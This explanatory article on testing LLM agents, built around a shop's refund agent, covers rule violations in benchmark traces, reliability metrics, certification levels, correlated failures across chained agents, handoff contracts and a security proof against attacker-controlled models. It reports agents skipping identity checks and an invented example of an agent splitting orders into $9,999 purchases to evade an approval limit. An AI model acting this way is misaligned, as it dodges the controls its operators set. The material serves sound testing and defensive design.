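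*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions, then checks each trace against them. In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations wanted to cancel the duplicates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cancelled the right two and got the full reward, but it broke a rule four times by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. It also remarked that the itinerary now made more sense, although the instructions ban subjective comments.

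Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with the full reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation of procedure. Much of that figure may come from that one rule about messages, which accounts for 449 of the 723 violations AgentPex found in the model's runs and came up in 128 of all 140 runs. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 runs would be clean without it.

Xiao and colleagues do make this calculation for a different model. They used ContrAgent to check 4,464 recorded τ²-bench runs against 37 rules and counted the tasks on which all four trials succeeded without a violation. Each cell below gives the share of tasks with four successes, then the share with four successes and no violations.

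| Model | Shop | Airline | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% → 0% | 36.0% → 0% | 25.4% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7, without the message rule | 59.6% → 59% | 36.0% → 26% | 25.4% → 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% → 46.5% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 19.3% → 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6% → 13.2% | 26.0% → 14.0% | 17.5% → 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% → 41.2% | 38.0% → 30.0% | 26.3% → 12.3% |

Claude 3.7 comes last everywhere when the message formatting rule is applied, but first in the shop when it isn't, since no other model succeeded four times on more than 52.6% of the tasks there. Whether a buyer should prefer or avoid this model therefore depends on whether the rule applies to the buyer's use.

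The rule's importance depends on what the agent writes. Writing "I'll cancel these two now" alongside a tool call is harmless, but writing "Your refund is complete" is harmful because the payment may still fail. A contract can treat these cases differently by making the general rule soft and adding a hard rule against announcing a result before the tool has returned it. Sharma and colleagues similarly call for policies that distinguish binding rules from advice.

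Other violations are more serious than their totals suggest. In the AgentPex runs, o4-mini never broke the message rule, but seven times it changed an account without checking the customer's identity. On 30 occasions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped a check after making a change. For a refund agent, seven skipped identity checks would be far worse than 449 messages in the wrong format.

Both methods have gaps. AgentPex relies on GPT-5 mini as a judge, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand, in which all 13 reported violations were real. ContrAgent gives the same verdict every time, but its 37 rules leave out anything that requires facts from the database. Checking the procedure also cannot replace checking the result. Sharma and colleagues tried to predict failed runs from one of AgentPex's seven scores, which rates how well the agent's replies follow the rules. Only 48% of the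 failed runs scored below 65 out of 100.

These models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer ones probably do better, but Claude Opus 4.6 still broke rules in the Soteria tests when the policy was only in its prompt.

### Several scores instead of one

A full test report should cover more than success and compliance. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across repeated runs, they compare the agent's results, the tools it used and their order, and the time and money it spent. A refund agent that reaches the same decision through different steps each time is harder to audit, even if the decision is always right.

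They measure robustness as a ratio, such as accuracy with failing tools divided by accuracy with working tools, and count any result above 1 as 1. This separates robustness from ability, but an agent that solves 20% of its tasks with or without failures gets a perfect score. The shop should therefore read the ratio alongside the success rate.

Their safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

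with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They keep it out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes. The product can hide them too. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs. This is the same weakness as in the risk priority numbers of the failure register, and the remedy is also the same: look at the severe cases separately.

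Hsu and colleagues use minimum results, called floors, instead of a combined score. The owner sets the floors before the first run, and a failed safety floor blocks the Profile however well the agent does on average. For an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts, one of their floors is that it never invents a fact in a draft report.

Comparisons between agents need particular caution because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out, rankings can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty, the software around the agent and the judge. For example, one agent may handle claims for lamps better than another but claims for furniture worse.

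### Who vouches for the result

The shop has an interest in good test results, and so does a company that sells refund agents. The Agent Reliability Profile therefore records who produced the evidence, on three levels:

| Level | What happens | What the owner may claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Asserted | Software compiles the owner's documents and settings; nobody runs the agent. | "This is what we believe we have deployed." |
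| 2, Validated | The owner tests the agent in its own environment. | No critical control failed under the tested conditions. |
| 3, Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the same kind of tests in that environment. | The same, with the test done by somebody else. |

Even the first level can uncover errors. If the policy allows an agent only to read records but its credentials also allow changes, the software flags the conflict. At the second level, testers find out whether the agent can change records in practice.

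The four elements of the agent's scope can have different levels, and the lowest is the Profile's overall level. If an outside assessor has verified the refund agent's permissions but nobody has tested whether it recognises claims outside its domain, the Profile as a whole is only asserted. A separate label marks agents that an assessor has tested in a shared environment with hidden tasks. Only that label allows comparison between companies, but it adds no assurance about how the agent behaves in the shop's own systems.

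A higher level makes the evidence more independent, but not necessarily stronger. If an assessor repeats the shop's 20 cases five times, the result is still consistent with a violation rate between 3.0% and 13.9%. A buyer should ask for the number of different cases as well as the level. Nobody has yet settled who counts as a qualified assessor, and Hsu and colleagues leave this to a later phase of their programme.

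### What ends a result's validity

A Profile expires on a fixed date or after a material change, whichever comes first. In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, it lasts one month. They also consider withdrawing every Profile automatically after a set number of days unless the owner renews it. Tuan and Sanyal's Trust Certificate likewise covers only one version of an agent, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

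Each Profile lists the changes that void it or require new tests. These typically include a new area of use, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, wider access, and a change of model or surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a bank uses an agent for payment problems, and the agent's vendor releases a new model version. The bank suspends the Profile until it has repeated the tests, and its governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

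Which changes require a complete retest is another of their open questions. For the refund agent, a cautious plan could look like this:

| Change | What it affects | What to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider retires the model | Possibly every decision | All four tiers |
| The shop adds a tool that issues store credit | The boundary, the contract and the choice between tools | New scenarios for store credit, then all four tiers |
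| The agent's credentials now also allow it to edit orders | The claim about permitted actions, which is false at once | Remove the permission and repeat Tier 1, or treat the agent as a new deployment |
| The limit rises from $100 to $150 | R04 and R08 | New cases around $150, claims between $100 and $150, and every safety scenario |
| The order database renames a field | Evidence under R02 | Tier 1 and all failure scenarios, then Tier 2 |

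When a policy changes, Song revises the contract first, then the scenarios, and then the agent. Otherwise the old tests would reject a correct $120 refund, and a developer in a hurry might delete the tests.

Song's release manifest records which versions belong together by listing everything that went into use at the same time: contract, prompt, model, tool descriptions, knowledge sources and grading instructions. If a release goes wrong, the shop restores everything on the list, because restoring only the old prompt could combine it with new tool descriptions it was never tested with. The shop can't restore a model after the provider switches it off, so it has to test a replacement before then.

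A second list, the run manifest, records each run's release, inputs, tool results and control decisions. When a customer complains on Friday about a refund from Tuesday, an employee can see which version of the agent made the decision and what information it had.

### Learning from real claims

When Song's software compares real runs with the scenarios after a release, it first looks for a match by the type of request, the tools used and the outcome, and then by similarity of wording. The shop can sort the problems it finds by what has to change:

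- **The agent or its data.** The agent paid although the refund history hadn't loaded. R06 and a scenario cover this, so engineers have to fix the agent or the software around it.
- **The scenarios.** The agent overlooked an injury that a customer described in Spanish. R08 covers the message, but all the test messages were in English.
- **The contract.** A lamp works but came with a foreign plug. The rules don't settle whether that counts as faulty, so the head of customer service has to decide.

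If a trace contains too little information to judge, it stays unassessed. Song prefers this to guessing, because a guess could send engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

The shop can also use real claims to measure how often the agent goes wrong on what customers actually send, which it can't do with invented cases. If employees check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no violation, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate among all its claims during that period was below 1%, provided the employees didn't overlook any. The sample has to be random because checking only the claims that led to complaints would miss customers who received too much money. If the model changes during the month, the shop has to count the claims before and after the change separately.

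## If each agent meets its contract, how reliable is the system they form?

Suppose the shop splits the refund job among four agents. One decides which item is faulty, another pays the refund, a third writes to the customer and a fourth closes the case. In testing, each met its contract on 95% of claims. How often the whole job goes right depends on whether the four contracts fit together and whether the agents tend to fail on the same claims.

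### When two contracts fit together

Hoare's rule lets a programmer connect two parts of a program if the first produces what the second needs. Bhardwaj extends this to agents. When agent A passes its work to agent B, the pair satisfies a combined contract if each agent satisfies its own contract and four conditions hold. The combined contract has A's preconditions, because A starts the work, and both agents' invariants and governance rules. It also has a handoff invariant, a property that must hold when the work passes from A to B.

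In the table, A is the refund agent and B is the agent that closes a case once the customer has the money.

| Condition | What it requires | Example at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compatible interfaces | A's output is of a type that B accepts. | B expects an order number and a payment confirmation, so A can't just send a note in free text. |
| Discharged assumptions | A's postcondition and the handoff invariant together imply B's precondition. | Every claim that reaches B must be one on which the customer has the money. |
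| Consistent governance | B's rules forbid nothing that A's rules allow. | If A may write to customers, B's rules may not forbid it. |
| Independent recovery | After any corrective action by A, B's precondition still holds. | If A's recovery ends with a person taking over an unpaid claim, B must not receive that claim as paid. |

The second condition catches the earlier bug in which the closing agent closed claims still waiting for a person. The shop can fix this without changing either agent by adding a handoff invariant, under which software forwards a claim only after the payment service has confirmed the refund.

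The governance condition is a poor fit for single-purpose agents. The shop has good reason to let the refund agent pay customers and forbid the closing agent from doing so, but this division of duties violates the condition. The condition also ignores actions that B may take but A may not, such as closing a case. The combined contract applies the refund agent's rules to both agents, so the closing agent would break those rules by closing a case. The shop can solve both problems by naming an agent in every rule, as in "the closing agent never pays". Each agent then has to obey only its own rules, and the condition becomes unnecessary.

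### What multiplication assumes

Real agents don't satisfy their contracts every time, so Bhardwaj adds a version with probabilities. If A and B satisfy their contracts with probabilities p_A and p_B, and the handoff invariant holds with probability p_h, then the pair satisfies the combined contract with a probability of at least

p_A × p_B × p_h

For five agents at 95% and four handoffs at 98%, Bhardwaj calculates

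0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.714

Nearly three runs in ten could therefore fail, even though each agent fails in only one run in 20. The allowed deviations from soft rules add up along the chain. If the refund agent and the closing agent may each deviate by 0.25, the theorem's limit on their combined deviation is 0.5 plus whatever the handoff adds.

Multiplying is justified only under a further premise, conditional independence:

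P(B succeeds | A succeeds and the handoff is valid) = P(B succeeds | the handoff is valid)

Once B has received a valid handoff, knowing that A succeeded must not change our estimate of B's chances. This could easily be false. Suppose one agent uses a customer's photo to identify the fault, and the next uses the same photo to check the amount. Both do worse with dark photos. If the first agent succeeded, the photo was probably clear, so the second is more likely to succeed too.

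In the formula, p_h must also be the share of valid handoffs among runs in which A has met its contract. The handoff rate across all runs could differ, and the premise doesn't cover that.

Bhardwaj says the premise holds if the agents run on separate instances of a model or come from different providers. He warns that if they share a model, the product may overestimate the system's reliability. He tested only single agents, so he couldn't check either claim.

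### The best and worst chain

It's possible to put limits on a chain's reliability without assuming anything about how its agents' failures are related. Take 100 claims and four agents that each fail on five of them. If all four fail on the same five claims, the chain handles 95 claims correctly. If they all fail on different claims, it loses 20 and handles 80. For m agents with reliabilities p₁ to p_m, the general rule is

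max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p

These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and nobody can improve on them by knowing only how reliable each agent is. For four equally reliable agents, they give:

| Reliability of each agent | Guaranteed floor | Product | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 99% |
| 95% | 80.0% | 81.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 60.0% | 65.6% | 90% |
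| 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |

If four agents in a chain are each 75% reliable, each fails on 25 claims out of 100. If no two fail on the same claim, the chain fails on all 100. In general, the lowest possible reliability of a chain of m agents is zero whenever their average reliability is 1 − 1/m or less.

In the sequel to the original paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this kind of floor as correct but useless. That is fair for agents that fail a quarter of the time, but a shop wouldn't let such agents handle refunds. For good agents in a short chain, the floor is almost as high as the product of their success rates, and the shop can calculate it by subtracting the sum of their failure rates from 100%. If four agents each fail on 1% of claims, at most 4% of claims can go wrong. In a long chain, the floor can be much lower than the product. With 20 agents that each succeed 95% of the time,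 the floor is zero and the product is 36%.

For two agents, the exact relationship is

P(both succeed) = p_A × p_B + covariance

The covariance is positive when the agents tend to fail on the same claims, zero when their failures are unrelated, and negative when they tend to fail on different claims. A chain whose agents share failures is therefore more reliable than the product would indicate, the opposite of what Bhardwaj originally warned.

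### Two agents on 18,000 missions

The sequel, a preprint from August 2026, measures how often agents fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave pairs of agents 18,000 short retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The first agent, which always ran on Mistral Small 24B, handed its work to the second. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had obeyed all its hard rules. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, but only in their own code repository. One of the researchers develops the software library that the study evaluates.

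The second agent ran on the same model as the first, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or a model from another vendor (Gemma 3 12B). Each condition had 6,000 missions, and the first agent failed on 38–39% of missions in all three. "Overlap" is the share of missions on which both agents failed, among those on which at least one failed.

| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both fail: if independent → observed | Overlap | Both succeed: if independent → observed |
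| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 37.2% | 14.6% → 36.3% | 90.0% | 38.1% → 59.7% |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 19.9% → 38.2% | 73.6% | 29.9% → 48.1% |
| Different model, different vendor | 36.9% | 14.0% → 33.1% | 79.5% | 39.2% → 58.3% |

In every row, the chain succeeded much more often than multiplication predicts, so the product is a cautious estimate. The researchers correctly predicted this result in their third hypothesis, but they called the product "anti-conservative", which would mean that it errs on the unsafe side.

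Ministral is a weaker model that often fails alone, which lowers its overlap with the first agent. The overlap figures therefore make it look as if agents from different vendors share more failures than agents from the same vendor. The odds ratio is a fairer comparison. It is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, and it would be 1 if the failures were unrelated. The ratio is about 784 for the same model, 131 for a different model from the same vendor and 107 for a model from another vendor.

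Changing the model therefore weakened the link considerably. The same happened in two smaller experiments, one with two agents working in parallel and one with three agents and a majority vote. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. The gap between 131 and 107 could be due to chance, and the researchers report that their prediction of a further drop failed. They disclose that they chose the odds ratio after seeing the data, but their preregistered measure also shows a weaker link for the other vendor's model than for the same model.

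The study tested only one substitute model from each vendor, so it can't show whether a company should buy from several vendors. The researchers acknowledge that it also can't separate the effect of a model's identity from the effect of its ability. To separate them, they would need two different models that fail equally often.

### Why the agents fail together

Some of the shared failures occur because the second agent works from the first agent's output, and bad input can make it fail whichever model it uses. In a side experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues used the stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent and kept Mistral Small as the second. On missions from the same generators, Mistral failed 5.9% of the time after Grok, compared with 37.2% after another instance of itself. Many of its failures in the main experiment therefore probably began with bad output from the first agent.

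Bad input can't explain everything, because the agents in the parallel and voting experiments never saw one another's work. In the voting experiment, two agents always ran on Mistral Small while the researchers changed the third agent's model. The overlap between those two stayed at 83–85%, with no significant change in any of 15 comparisons. This makes it less likely that the effects of changing the model came from something else, such as a change at the provider during the roughly four hours of testing.

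A third possibility is that some missions were too hard for all the models. Even agents from different vendors shared most of their failures, so a shared model can't be the only cause. The experiment limited each output to 160 tokens, so any agent could have failed a mission that needed a longer answer. Likewise, if the shop's agents mostly fail on blurry photos, they could fail together even if each used a different model.

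Bhardwaj's premise concerns only runs with a valid handoff. The 90.0% figure also includes missions that the first agent had already spoiled, so it isn't a strict test of the premise. But it does show that a company can't safely treat two instances of one model as independent.

For a chain, the shop can avoid the premise altogether by using a rule that always holds:

P(A and B succeed) = P(A succeeds) × P(B succeeds | A succeeds)

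In the same-model condition, the first agent succeeded on 3,634 of 6,000 missions, or 60.6%. The second succeeded on 3,582 of those, or 98.6%. Multiplying the two rates gives 59.7%, which matches the observed rate for the system. Using the second agent's overall success rate of 62.8% instead would give too low a result, because that rate includes missions the first agent had already failed. The shop should therefore test its closing agent on claims that the refund agent has handled correctly, in the form the refund agent passes them on.

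### When the second agent is a check

Shared failures have the opposite effect when the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose one agent writes replies to customers and another reviews them, and each fails on 10% of claims. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of claims. Now suppose they have the 90% overlap from the experiment. If x is the share of claims on which both fail, at least one fails on 20% − x, so

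x / (0.20 − x) = 0.90

which gives x ≈ 9.5%. Of 100 bad replies, the reviewer would catch about five. If the two failed independently, it would catch 90.

Positive covariance between two agents' successes raises the chance that both succeed and the chance that both fail. This makes a chain more reliable, because a chain needs every agent to succeed, but it makes a writer and reviewer less reliable, because a mistake gets through only when both of them fail.

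The 9.5% is an illustration, not a forecast. The 90% overlap comes from agents that fail on almost 40% of missions, and overlap can be much lower when failures are rare or one agent fails more often than the other. It was 29% in the side experiment with Grok. If the odds ratios carried over to agents that fail 10% of the time, both would fail on 9.0% of claims with the same model and on 7.5% with the other vendor's model. The reviewer would then catch about 10 of every 100 bad replies in the first case and 25 in the second. No agent in the study reviewed another's work, so a reviewer with its own checklist or access to the payment records might do better.

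A vote among three agents is less affected. Bhardwaj and colleagues take three agents that each succeed 61% of the time and accept the majority's result. If their failures were independent, the vote would fail 34% of the time. With one plausible pattern of shared failures, it would fail about 37% of the time. A single agent fails 39% of the time, so the vote would lower the failure rate by about two percentage points instead of five.

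Other researchers have found shared errors in larger models and across vendors, but they tested the models on questions, not on tasks with tools. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong answer. The vote also included weaker models, which may explain some of the gap between the vote and the best model.

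Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. In one comparison, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Buying from two vendors may therefore provide less diversity than the buyer expects.

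The shop would do better to check refund amounts with a program that compares each payment with the price in the order record. If that price were wrong, though, both the program and the refund agent would miss the error.

### A floor from joint outcomes

The shop can measure how often its agents succeed together, instead of assuming independence or assuming nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues turn such measurements into a certificate, a lower limit on the reliability of the whole system. They run the agents on the same missions and record how often each agent, each pair and, if possible, each group of three succeeds. They put a confidence interval around each figure. A program then searches all patterns of success and failure that fit these intervals and reports the one in which the whole system succeeds least often.

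Suppose three agents each succeed on 60 missions out of 100, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5. Of the first agent's 60 successes, the second agent shares 46.5 and so does the third. Two groups of 46.5 within 60 must have at least

46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33

missions in common. All three agents therefore succeed on at least 33% of missions, and on at most 46.5%. Multiplying would give 21.6%.

Engineers often fill in the missing information with a standard statistical model, which gives 39.2% in this example. Data on single agents and pairs aren't enough to check whether that is right. In a simulation where the true figure was 33%, more data made the estimate more precise without correcting its error. As a result, a lower limit that was supposed to be correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% with 2,000. The certificate's lower limit was correct in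 every trial.

The researchers also applied the certificate to four agents running on the same model across 717 missions. With figures for single agents and pairs, the certified floor was 24.55%. Adding figures for the four groups of three raised it to 41.16%. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of missions. Without sampling error, the same figures would place the success rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

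The shop wouldn't need the certificate here. All four agents ran on the same missions, so it could count how often they all succeeded. That count gives a standard 95% lower limit of about 50%, higher than the certificate's 41%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also recommend counting when the whole system has run together. The certificate is useful when the shop has joint results for some groups of agents but not for all four together. Testing each agent separately isn't enough, because it doesn't show which failures coincide.

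Partial data are also risky for a chain. Mistral Small's results after Grok and after another instance of itself show how much an agent's reliability can depend on the agent before it. Joint results from one arrangement may therefore not apply to another. The researchers limit each certificate to the mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents they tested. The number of possible patterns to search also doubles with each added agent, from 16 for four agents to more than a million for 20.

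### Watching the results as they arrive

A shop that runs all four agents together might check the success rate every day and stop testing as soon as it looks good enough. Stopping then overstates reliability, because a lucky streak can end the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues address this problem with a method based on betting.

Suppose the shop wants to show that the system succeeds more than 80% of the time. It starts with one imaginary dollar, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If the true success rate is 80%, these bets neither gain nor lose on average, since

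0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

The shop issues the certificate if the dollar ever grows to $20, which takes at least 26 successful claims. If each claim has at most an 80% chance of success, whatever happened on earlier claims, the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often the shop checks. In the researchers' simulations, that probability was 4.7%. The method uses only whether the whole job went right, so it needs no assumption about how the agents' failures are related.

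Later failures don't cancel the certificate. In one test it remained in force, as the mathematics requires, after the researchers fed the system 340 failures in a row. The certificate is evidence that the success rate exceeded 80% at some point during the test, not that it still does. When the shop changes a model or adds an agent, it should restart the test with one dollar.

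## What must be agreed where one agent hands work to another?

Two agents can each pass their own tests and still fail when they work together. Suppose the shop adds a lookup agent, which finds orders for customers who don't know their order number and sends the refund agent a list called "recent orders". The lookup agent's developers took "recent" to mean ordered within the last 30 days. The refund agent's rules count 30 days from delivery, so its developers took "recent" to mean delivered within the last 30 days. A customer ordered a lamp 40 days ago, and it arrived broken this week. The lookup agent finds no order from the last 30 days and returns an empty list, so the refund agent tells her she has nothing to refund.

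Testing each agent separately can't reveal this mismatch, however many cases the shop uses, because testers judge the lookup agent's lists by order date and give the refund agent lists they wrote themselves by delivery date. Comparing the written conditions may not reveal it either, because the same term, "recent orders", describes both what the lookup agent delivers and what the refund agent requires. To find the fault, the shop has to define the term in both contracts, or run both agents on an order that meets one definition but not the other.

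tianpan.co's *The Composition Testing Gap* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which one agent takes "recent" to mean the last 30 days and another takes it to mean anything in the text it received. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a more dangerous invented example. After a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it won't fail but can't yet carry a full load. A second agent takes "stable" to mean repaired and announces that residents can use power normally, which causes another blackout.

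A shared data format doesn't prevent such errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even a labelled field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the sender and the receiver.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures in seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They didn't start from a fixed list. Experts read about 150 traces, described what had gone wrong and grouped the descriptions. They then refined the definitions until independent annotators largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.88. The result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, with 14 failure modes in three groups:

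- **System design** (five modes), such as an agent that leaves its assigned role or doesn't know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents** (six modes). An agent restarts the conversation, doesn't ask for clarification, drifts from the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its own reasoning.
- **Task verification** (three modes), such as stopping too early or checking the result badly.

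The current version of the study covers 1,642 traces, and 32.3% of the failures are in the between-agents category. People annotated 210 of the traces, and a language model labelled the rest.

That share is a poor estimate of how often handoffs fail. It includes cases where an agent acts against its own reasoning, which can happen without a second agent and which Bi and colleagues count among the failures of single agents. It may also leave out some handoff failures, since an annotator could reasonably blame the "recent orders" failure on system design because nobody had defined the term. The share depends on the frameworks and tasks in the sample too, so the shop can't assume that a third of its failures will arise between agents.

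Later work has partly confirmed MAST's categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied them to three failures in teams of agents that estimated probabilities. Two of the failures fit, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint to agree, matched no single mode well.

*AgentAsk* (2025) looks only at handoffs and sorts 824 annotated cases into four types of error. Corrupted intermediate results make up 36.8%, missing content 29.1%, ambiguous references 27.3%, and tasks that don't suit the receiving agent 6.8%. The "recent orders" failure would be an ambiguous reference. These percentages are shares of handoff errors, so they don't show how common such errors are overall.

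In a report for the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid and colleagues consider agents that all belong to one organisation. They name six failure modes, some of which have no close counterpart in MAST. One is that similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, which the experiments with Mistral Small measured. Another is conformity, where agents accept a mistake that another agent states confidently, and each agreement makes the next more likely.

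Reid and colleagues also give an invented example of conflicting goals, in which one agent has to keep a shop's shelves full and another has to limit the money tied up in stock. The second agent starts to require approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Reid and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but their example shows that agents can understand every message and do their own jobs well, yet still work against each other. Somebody has to decide how much stock the company wants before either agent can have a sensible contract.

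### One claim through a handoff contract

Song therefore starts with a contract for the whole system, which sets its intended result, total budget and prohibitions. Each agent then gets its own contract. An "interaction contract" covers each point where responsibility, evidence or permissions pass from one agent to another.

Take the shop's team of four again. For the broken $64 lamp, the agent that assesses the damage could send the paying agent this:

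| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Item and amount | Order 4417, one brass lamp, $64 paid |
| Verified facts | The carrier delivered it on 4 October; the payment system showed no earlier refund at 10:02 |
| Hypothesis | The lamp broke in transit |
| Known gaps | The photo shows the lamp but not the box |
| Owner of the change | The paying agent |
| Allowed actions | Refund up to $64 on order 4417, to the original card |
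| Retry key | 4417-lamp-refund |
| Limits | Two more handoffs and two minutes; after that, a person gets the claim |

Every required field needs a definition as well as a name. "Delivered on 4 October" is harder to misinterpret than "recent". Including the time of the lookup lets the paying agent check that the refund history is still current.

The handoff separates facts from hypotheses because a guess can easily sound like a fact after two agents have rephrased it. Under Song's rule, a later agent may treat a hypothesis as a fact only if it finds independent evidence. Applied strictly, this rule would block most refunds, since nobody can prove when a lamp broke. The shop therefore has to state in the contract that a clear photo and the customer's account are enough for a refund.

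Only one agent may make each kind of change. For example, the assessing agent may propose a refund, but only the paying agent may issue it. If the agent that writes to customers could also issue refunds, a customer who complained about a delay might be refunded twice.

Authority can only shrink as work is passed on. In Song's rule, an agent that receives a task may do at most

what the delegating agent may do ∩ what the original caller may request

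Suppose the software that coordinates claims may refund up to $100 on any order, and the customer may claim only on her own orders. The paying agent can then refund up to $100 on her orders, and the handoff narrows this to $64 on one order. Software outside the agents calculates the permissions at each step, so no agent can grant itself more by writing a different number.

If the assessing agent counts as the one that delegates, the rule would stop the paying agent from paying refunds, because the assessing agent can't pay them itself. The shop avoids this by having the coordinating software hold the authority for the whole claim and give each agent only the authority for its own part.

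The retry key deals with the late payment confirmation listed in the failure register. If the paying agent sends the refund again with the same key, the payment service returns the first result and doesn't pay twice. The software must derive the key from the claim and the item, because if it creates a new key for every attempt, the payment service can't recognise the repeat.

The limits end any exchange in which two agents keep sending a claim back and forth, like the pair that ran up the $47,000 bill. Delegated work must also stay within the claim's token budget. Song wants tests for such loops, contradictory findings, partial results after a timeout, outdated shared data and agents that use different versions of the format. AWS also lists testing failures only in isolation, without simulating lost messages or handoffs that time out, as a mistake.

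Song hasn't tested these rules in an experiment, but other work supports writing the state of a task into fixed fields. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) found that structured state raised the share of tasks that met every criterion by 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points across all six receiving models. Handoffs were still unreliable. With structured state, GPT-5.4 met almost 93% of the criteria on average, but only 52.1% of its tasks met every criterion. For the model Kimi, structured state lowered the average score by 3.3 points even though 67 more tasks met every criterion, so the average alone would have suggested that the structure did harm.

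*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how a restriction weakens when an agent rewrites it. A summary can turn "stop until a person approves" into a caveat, and a mention of an earlier approval can replace a current one. A second model audited the handoffs and found no loss when the restriction reached the next agent directly, but some loss when the message put a deadline before the restriction. The shop should therefore use software to copy restrictions from one handoff to the next, and let agents rewrite only the description of the case.

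### Seven conditions for a chain of controls

Even well-defined fields can change on the way to the payment service. The paying agent writes "original card", and other software converts this into a card number. If that software is faulty or an attacker controls it, it may insert the number of a different card. A digital signature on the output proves which program produced the number, but not that the number is right.

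Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, try to carry security guarantees through such a chain. They describe each component by a contract

C = (A, G, P, M)

where A and G are its assumptions and guarantees, P the fields it must leave unchanged, and M the changes it may make if it can justify them. Seven conditions then have to hold:

| Condition | What it requires | Example at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
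| C1, authenticated origin | The chain starts from a signed grant by a trusted issuer. | The shop's own software opens the claim on order 4417. |
| C2, compatible contracts | Earlier steps have established everything a component assumes. | A policy check has approved the refund before other software prepares the payment. |
| C3, continuity | Every change to a protected field has independent evidence. | A trusted directory confirms which card paid for the order. |
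| C4, no amplification | Authority grows only through a separate grant, and untrusted data needs a release before it can fill a protected field. | A customer's note can't raise the limit to $500. |
| C5, exact binding | The approval covers one exact action. | Approval for order 4417 doesn't work for order 4471. |
| C6, freshness | The last checkpoint confirms that the approval is still valid and unused. | A payment at 10:06 fails if the shop withdrew the approval at 10:05. |
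| C7, complete mediation | No route to the protected effect avoids the checkpoint. | No agent can pay by running code instead of calling the refund tool. |

Zheng and Yang prove that if all seven hold, every protected effect has a complete record linking it to its original authorisation. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures or produce two different messages with the same digital fingerprint. The result holds even if an attacker fully controls the language model.

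Much of the conclusion is already in the premises. If every payment has to pass a checkpoint that rejects any payment without a valid record, then every completed payment has one. The theorem is still useful as a checklist, because each condition corresponds to something an engineer can inspect. C7 is the hard condition to meet in a real company, where a forgotten script may also have access to the payment service.

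The tests used no language model. They ran 2,560 simulated attacks, made up of 20 variations of 32 kinds of fault in each of four fields, including finance and workplace email. The full system prevented harm in all of them. It also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision. The best incomplete version, which checked the policy early and the exact action at the end but not what happened in between, allowed harm in 65.6% of attacks.

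Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, designed both the faults and the incomplete versions, so the 65.6% is the share of their chosen faults that the version missed. Another selection would give a different figure. They say the results test whether the program meets its specification, and warn against reading them as a real-world failure rate. When they removed one protection at a time, the program missed the most faults without the record of where each value originated, the contract checks, or complete mediation. Removing any one of these three let the fault through in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and field.

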